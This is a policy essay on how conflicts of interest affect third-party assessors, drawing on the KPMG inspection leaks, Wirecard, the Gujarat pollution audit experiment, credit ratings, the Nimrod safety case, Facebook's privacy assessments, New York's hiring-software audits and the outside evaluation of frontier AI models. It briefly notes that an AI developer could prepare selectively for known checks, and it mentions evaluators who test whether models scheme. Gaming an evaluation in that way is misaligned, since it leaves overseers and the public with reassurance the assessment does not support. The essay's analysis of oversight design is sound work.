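KPMG undermined the inspections by learning in advance which of its audits would be checked. From 2015 it hired staff from the PCAOB, who brought confidential lists of those audits or got them from a colleague still working there. About half of KPMG's inspected audits had been deficient. Its partners used the lists to go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived, so those audits no longer showed how the firm usually worked. A partner reported the scheme in 2017, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over the scheme and over cheating in staff training exams. An AI developer that knows which tests or records a reviewer will check could prepare in the same way.

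Rotation rules and a public regulator did not prevent the audit failure at Wirecard, a German payments company. The company collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about ten years. For several of those years, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee about money supposedly held in Singapore, without getting confirmation directly from the bank. Checking a bank balance is among the most basic tasks in auditing and requires little judgement. Journalists and investors had been publishing doubts about Wirecard for years before it collapsed.

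KPMG did better than EY at Wirecard. In late 2019, after press reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's profit. EY later refused to approve the next set of accounts. Wirecard chose and paid both firms, but KPMG had no earlier opinions to defend and had a specific allegation to check.

Germany's audit regulator had its own conflict of interest. Its head traded Wirecard shares in the spring of 2020, while his agency was looking into EY's work, and he lost his job. In 2023 the regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years. After the scandal, Germany removed the extensions that had let companies keep the same audit firm for more than ten years.

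### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB, the inspector with the best record of improving audits, has been under political attack for the past two years. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

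The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* set spending at $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and planned to reduce staff from 864 to 817. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. These cuts are modest compared with abolishing the board, and most of its inspectors are still at work.

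The planned changes to the rules may matter more. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is also redesigning its inspections, and one board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that inspectors should look more at firms' quality systems and less at individual audits, which would need fewer staff. That would cost less, but a firm with excellent written procedures can still fail to do basic checks, such as confirming a client's balance with its bank.

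The board keeps its powers under the 2002 act, including annual inspections of the largest firms. It has never been allowed to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix them within a year. Firms can also contest findings before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC. Kramer quotes a large law firm advising clients that there has never been a better time to do so.

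Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm that dislikes the PCAOB's findings can't switch to another inspector. But the SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, and proposals for a similar body for AI would have to settle who holds those powers.

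## What changes when someone other than the client chooses or pays the assessor?

The best evidence on how audits turn out when someone other than the client chooses the auditor comes from the experiment in Gujarat. Economists took the choice of pollution auditor away from about half of the factories and left it with the rest. The 2002 reforms can't show the effect of such a change.

### How factories bought clean reports

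In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state was letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to undergo a yearly environmental audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, supported the later experiment.) Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

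To keep the auditors honest, the court had required them to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these rules achieved little. Auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it considered them unreliable. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't acting on them.

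The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which weren't allowed to audit these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

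Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. For dust in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, where a reading would look compliant but not suspiciously good.

| | Old system | New system |
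|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first two rows cover all pollutants. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

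Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%, which made a report of compliance much more informative. Even if auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, only 66% of the readings they reported as compliant were truly compliant under the old system (56/85), compared with 92% under the new one (62/67).

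Back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have reported those very low readings. Many auditors must therefore have made up plausible numbers to save the cost of measuring, so some of the old system's errors came from skipped measurements.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the possibility that better auditors volunteered for it doesn't explain the results.

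### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings between plants). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that helped to run the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system had a large influence on the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. However, they had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

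More honest reports hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limit. The plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished few others severely. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

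The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing altogether. About 30% of plants in both systems filed no report in the first year, although the law allowed the regulator to shut them down.

The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the benefit estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

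### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment tested several changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. It therefore can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. This is a problem for anyone who cites the Gujarat experiment to support paying AI auditors from a common fund while developers still choose them.

The effects of the four changes can still be partly separated. Auditors in the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other three changes must have had some combined effect. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system and stayed flat in the old one. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had its own effect. They may be right, but they also reassigned auditors at the start of that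 year, which could explain part of the rise.

Higher fees were probably necessary but not enough. The researchers estimated that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor who cared only about money and did not fear being caught would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing the numbers.

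Back-checks made auditors fear being caught. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who made up the results of ten visits would have only an 11% chance of avoiding a back-check (0.8 to the tenth power). Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked without the other changes. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if another of their plants had recently been back-checked, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

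Taking away the plant's choice of auditor and back-checking the audits also make each other more effective. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still offer a bribe, but back-checks raise the price of that bribe because the auditor risks losing future work. If the plant could choose, an auditor known for leniency would keep attracting clients even with occasional back-checks.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

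The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it took effect only in 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor plants choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie reports that by 2019 the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said that only the feasible suggestions had gone ahead. 3ie suspects that a lack of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, held back the rest.

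Dropping the back-checks removed a deterrent and the best way to find out whether the reform was still working. Without repeated measurements, the experiment could not have shown that auditors had become more honest, because readers cannot tell from a report alone that the auditor invented a number.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but kept letting plants certify themselves. National rules came much later, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors. However, the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company being audited) among an auditor's duties, so clients may still be able to choose their auditor in some cases. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. Policy Circle's *Environment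 Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, both of which were part of the Gujarat experiment.

### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit raters, who grade how likely borrowers are to repay, moved in the opposite direction. John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book on American railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return on it, even though he relied largely on public information and no regulation depended on his grades.

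For the next six decades investors paid for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two firms' ratings of the same bonds, so differences in the bonds' risk could not explain differences in the ratings. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both firms, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds on which S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the expected fees were higher or because the borrower was weaker.

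A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a study of the same switches, found that when raters paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies were later more profitable. Issuers may have given the raters they paid information that other raters lacked. Private information matters most for weak borrowers, so it could explain some of what Jiang and colleagues found. It is harder to see why it would raise ratings more for bonds with high fees, unless large issuers have more of it to share.

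Later evidence suggests that the client's influence grows over time. Mählmann's *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency received better ratings than similar companies but were no less likely to default. Investors paid less for those companies' bonds, so they seem to have noticed this.

The evidence from today's rating agencies is more mixed. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Who pays is evidently only one influence on quality, and a firm's size and good access to information can outweigh it. But S&P's lead doesn't show that issuer payment is harmless, because S&P might do better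 still if someone else paid it.

### Competition for readers and competition for clients

A competitor can make an assessor more careful or more lenient, depending on whose business they are competing for. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began covering each company. After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings followed changes in credit risk more closely, and its rating changes gave investors more information. S&P kept the same clients and fees, but investors could now compare its ratings with those of an agency that the issuer hadn't hired. But Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were already worried about, and S&P might have watched those more closely anyway.

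The new coverage also changed what companies disclosed. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones was rating their company, especially where the issuer-paid ratings tended to be inflated. Managers have less to gain from hiding a problem that somebody else is likely to publicise.

Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P for the fees that issuers pay to be rated. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to bond yields and predicted default less well. Opinion shopping would produce this pattern, because a third agency gives a dissatisfied issuer another place to seek a rating. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) concluded that differences between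 industries explained both Fitch's share and the higher ratings, and found no effect of competition after allowing for them.

Gujarat's old audit market fits the more pessimistic view. Dozens of audit firms competed to sell reports for less than the cost of an honest audit. Even there, a companion study found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants apparently wanted credible reports, but too few to make honest auditing the norm.

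### The plan to assign raters

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, which later collapsed. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated such securities. Under the plan, proposed by senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, a board with a majority of investor representatives would have assigned an agency to each new security. The board could have used a lottery or rotation, and could have considered agencies' past accuracy. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, and could have bought more from agencies of their choice.

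The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the plan with a study by the SEC. It required the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards if the agency judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never adopted a system, so nobody knows how assignment would have worked for ratings.

Defenders of the existing model think the plan was unnecessary. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank securities by risk, but a bank deciding how much capital to hold against a security also needs to know how likely that security is to default.

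### Less expert assessors, biased investors and captured officials

An assessor chosen by lottery may know less than one chosen by the client. In Gujarat this mattered little, because any certified team could take the same readings with standard equipment. Financial audits take longer to learn, and in Italy audit quality was lower in the first years after a client changed audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, so that auditors have time to use what they learn. Whoever runs the lottery can also restrict it to specialists, if there are enough of them.

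Back-checks also work best for things that can be measured twice. A second team can sample the same waste water ten days later, or rerun a test on the same version of an AI model. But if two assessors disagree about whether a model's overall risk is "very low", that is much weaker evidence that the first was careless or biased.

Letting the people who rely on an opinion choose the assessor can introduce a different bias, because investors don't always want accuracy. An investor who has bet against a bond may welcome a harsh rating, while one who owns it may prefer a generous one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that on at least three occasions, Egan-Jones's founder and main analyst learned whether a client would gain from a rise or a fall. Regulation can make this worse, because many financial firms must hold more capital against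 low-rated bonds and so have a reason to want high ratings on risky bonds that pay well. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which fits that incentive.

The investors in these cases are like clients who need a favourable opinion. A company that wants to use an AI model might prefer a lenient certificate if it protected the company from lawsuits. Members of the public who would be harmed have no such reason to want leniency, but they are less able to organise and pay for an assessment.

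A central body that assigns assessors can come under the influence of industry or government. Random assignment limits this by preventing officials from picking a friendly auditor, but somebody still decides which auditors are eligible, what they earn and whether they keep their licences. India's 2025 environmental audit rules give most of these powers to the central government. Under the rules, a government official's report prevails over an auditor's when the two conflict. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that this arrangement replaces one opaque decision-maker with another and offers no protection against bias when the government owns the plant. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may be unable to tell when an official has overruled an auditor.

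## What happened when manufacturers and technology companies hired their own assessors?

Assessing an aircraft, a social network or hiring software resembles assessing an AI model more closely than auditing accounts does. Britain's Nimrod aircraft, Facebook's privacy programme and New York City's rules on hiring software all depended on commissioned assurance. A public authority oversaw each arrangement but relied heavily on what the assessed party or its assessor reported.

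### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct hot enough to ignite it.

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. Its Nimrod project team had the manufacturer, BAE Systems, write most of the safety case for the Nimrod, and used QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems was partly judging its own designs, because its predecessor companies had fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about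 1989.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft XV230 was one it had neither resolved nor classified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained.

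QinetiQ could have caught this by reading the reports. According to Haddon-Cave, it sent a poorly briefed employee to the most important meeting, asked no intelligent questions there and later approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's project team did not read them carefully either, and it then dealt with the unresolved hazards itself and rated the fire risk "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

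Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, but that record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the 3/*n* rule described earlier, 30 years without such a fire would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 10% for the whole fleet. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 15 years, which raises that figure to 20%. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 was also a warning.

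It is hard to say how much of this failure came from conflicts of interest. BAE Systems hid the gaps from a paying customer, apparently for commercial reasons. QinetiQ's client was the project team, which wanted the paperwork finished, and Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". But the belief that the aircraft was safe was probably sincere, and an adviser chosen by someone else might have shared it. That adviser could still have seen that the work was unfinished just by opening the reports.

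Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he describes consultants who may never have seen the aircraft they were writing about and who tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Auditors mostly checked whether the safety cases had followed the right process, not whether their arguments were sound. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard the same complaint about railway audits.

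He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the safety cases themselves instead of hiring more outsiders, with a major role for the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft. He also wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent authority to oversee airworthiness, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). Anthropic's risk reports follow part of this advice, since the company writes them itself and the name does not imply safety.

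### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is at fault. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says it is always possible to argue that a system is safe and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. People who set out to prove that a system is safe concentrate on the evidence that supports their goal, a tendency called confirmation bias. This can happen without a fee or client, so changing who hires the argument's author would not eliminate it.

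Leveson wants engineers to look for ways a system could cause harm. In one assessment she describes, people who were not advocates for an American missile defence system looked for ways it might launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended, so a search for faulty parts would have missed them. This is good evidence for looking for danger directly, but weaker evidence against safety cases, because it does not compare her method with a well-made safety case for the same system.

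She also overstates what the Nimrod inquiry found. Her slides say it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave blamed the poor quality of the Nimrod's safety case, along with the aircraft's design and years of organisational upheaval. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil and gas, defended them in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much effort into challenging the operator's argument. He considers Nimrod a poor test of safety cases because the ministry's version was seriously flawed. He also found no source for Leveson's statement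 that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

Accident figures are unlikely to settle the dispute, because major disasters are rare and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things at the same time. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, which found that writing a safety case sometimes made an organisation examine its operations systematically for the first time. That is a benefit, but it does not show that the finished documents were unbiased.

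Leveson has also suggested that regulators who review a safety case can start to think like the people who wrote it. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin questioned how serious this problem was. He asked why it did not plague the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. His argument looks weaker since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had delegated much of that model's certification to Boeing.

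Some supporters of safety cases now accept part of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to reduce this bias by making authors stop after each layer of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. He distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument does not support it. For example, the rupture of a duct in 2004 was evidence against the claim that the Nimrod's ducts were safe. The refuelling equipment added in 1989 made a 30-year record a poor argument for safety, though it did not show that the aircraft was dangerous.

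Hawkins illustrates his method with an insulin pump but does not test whether the method makes safety case authors less biased. They could follow its steps as mechanically as BAE Systems followed the old ones, so the method also calls for independent review. The Nimrod had a nominally independent reviewer, but it lacked the capable regulator Wilkinson describes, separate from the organisation that wanted to keep the aircraft flying. An AI developer that approves its own safety case is in a similar position to the ministry.

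### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about their privacy. An order finalised in 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's leaders and veterans recognised potential conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

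The order asked the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were appropriate and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance. PwC certified this for the two years to February 2017. Reuters' *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that Cambridge Analytica had access to Facebook users' data during that period.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data through a personality-quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's settings also let it collect information about their friends, bringing the total to as many as 87 million people. *FOIA Cases*, by the privacy group EPIC, dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. EPIC obtained PwC's 2017 report only through a freedom of information request, and the copy it received was redacted (EPIC, 2018), so the people whose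 privacy was at stake could not see everything that supported PwC's conclusion.

PwC's opinion may have been true on its own terms, since reasonable assurance is not a guarantee and a company can operate its listed controls and still allow harm. But the FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had used deceptive settings to share data with apps downloaded by users' friends, and had not dealt adequately with apps it knew were breaking its rules. If the controls PwC examined did not address these central privacy risks, PwC should have questioned whether the controls were appropriate, which the order also asked it to judge.

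PwC's next assessment was far less favourable. It found Facebook's safeguards ineffective between 2017 and February 2019, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook had again chosen and paid PwC, so that arrangement did not make criticism impossible. But by the time PwC reported, the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating, which made a favourable opinion riskier for PwC. Facebook's controls may also have got worse, or PwC may have tested them more thoroughly. We can't tell from the published reports which of these mattered most.

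In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor now had to gather its own facts and test samples instead of relying mainly on statements by Facebook's managers. It also had to report every quarter to a new committee of independent directors. The order forbade Facebook from misleading the assessor and let the FTC approve or remove it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally each quarter. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* considered this one of the most important changes.

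The first assessment under the new order found real problems, and in 2023 the FTC cited such findings when it proposed further restrictions on Facebook's parent company, Meta. The company still paid the assessor, so an assessor paid by its client could produce a critical report. But the new order changed the assessor's methods, its access and the regulator's role at the same time, and Facebook was under much closer scrutiny than before. A single report can't show which of these changes made it more critical than earlier ones, or whether the assessor found everything it should have.

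The FTC had a say in who assessed Facebook under the first order too, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in who reviews Anthropic. Approving the assessor does little unless the approver also examines the questions the assessor asks and the evidence it gathers.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have them audited for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor must be independent. It can't have helped develop or use the tool, and it can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software company. But either company can still choose and pay the auditor.

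The audit is mostly a calculation. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most often selected group.

If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the software identifies good candidates.

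In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because some used no such software and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

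Employers have considerable discretion because the law covers only tools that substantially help or replace human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other factors. An employer that treats the output as one of several equal factors therefore needs no audit, even if recruiters follow it in practice. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, and they do not have to publish their reasons.

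Nearly all the audits that the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish them. An audit with a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. But the fine for a first violation is at most $500, and later violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each, though these fines can accumulate daily.

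Even a small number of published audits could look reassuring if employers with higher ratios are more likely to publish. Suppose that 60 of 100 employers have ratios above 0.8, and 10% of them publish. If only 1% of the other 40 publish, about 94% of published audits (6 out of 6.4) will show a ratio above 0.8, although only 60% of employers have one. This would happen even if every auditor were honest and every calculation correct.

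In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were not proven, but the difference is too large to attribute to a few borderline cases.

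The department had the most trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post audits, according to a Comptroller's office newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Candidates often did not know that software was screening them, so they had no reason to complain. This made employers that disclosed nothing harder to catch than those that published an audit. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations to get the department to look for violations itself.

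### What the cases share and where they differ

In all three cases, someone other than the public controlled the question the assessor answered. QinetiQ's role was never clearly defined, and it approved a process instead of checking whether the aircraft was safe. Much of PwC's job was to certify the controls that Facebook had put in place. New York's auditors calculate a prescribed ratio, and employers first decide whether the law applies to them. In the last two cases, a favourable result could be technically correct and still reassure the public more than it should.

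The cases differ in how much an independently chosen assessor would have helped. It might have helped at Facebook, where PwC had an incentive to keep its client and the assessment required a lot of judgement. On the Nimrod, the more basic need was for someone to read the reports. In New York, a city-appointed auditor would make little difference if employers could still decide that their software needed no audit. Similarly, a rule about who picks the reviewer would have limited effect if AI developers could decide which models need review and which findings to publish.

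The Nimrod and Facebook assessments became famous because something went wrong, so as evidence they have the same limits as the lawsuits over legal opinions. Wright and colleagues and the Comptroller studied groups of employers that were not chosen because of a scandal, which gives a better picture of ordinary compliance. But they could not measure how much auditors favoured their clients, because they had no independently commissioned audits for comparison.

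## On what terms do outsiders assess frontier AI models now?

Most outsiders who test advanced AI models have the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field at the end of 2025. Seeing an unreleased model or a company's internal documents requires the developer's permission. The developer therefore usually decides who does the most informative assessments, even when it doesn't pay the assessors.

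### Who assesses, and who pays them

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing any one developer's goodwill would not threaten its finances.

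Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models scheme against their developers, thinks developers should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges clients the market rate because a healthy industry would pay its evaluators fairly. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the developer.

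In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit public benefit corporation, raised money from venture investors and began building software to monitor AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) said it would first seek customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Some of these are likely to be companies it evaluates, which would make Apollo like an audit firm that sells consulting to its audit clients. The published summary of Apollo's conflict rules bars other grants and investments from companies it evaluates but doesn't mention software sales. Apollo has reserved a board seat for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations.

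The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so taxpayers fund it and no developer can hire or dismiss it. But developers give it access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues say that government institutes have tried deeper access than most evaluators get, including to models' written reasoning and internal documentation. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do most of the assessment. The institute also funds some private assessment. It donates to METR and once contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception.

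Accounting and certification firms mostly examine how a company is run. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Neither establishes whether a particular model is dangerous.

| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Access |
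|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer agrees to work with it | Donors, though developers provide free use of their models | Ranges from tests before release to confidential documents and work on site |
| Apollo Research | The client | Usually the client, with some support from philanthropy and investors | Set by each contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Sometimes includes models' reasoning and internal documents |
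| Accounting and certification firms | The client | The client | Records and staff relevant to the standard |

Control over publication is harder to compare because most contracts are secret. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can usually influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public sees of it.

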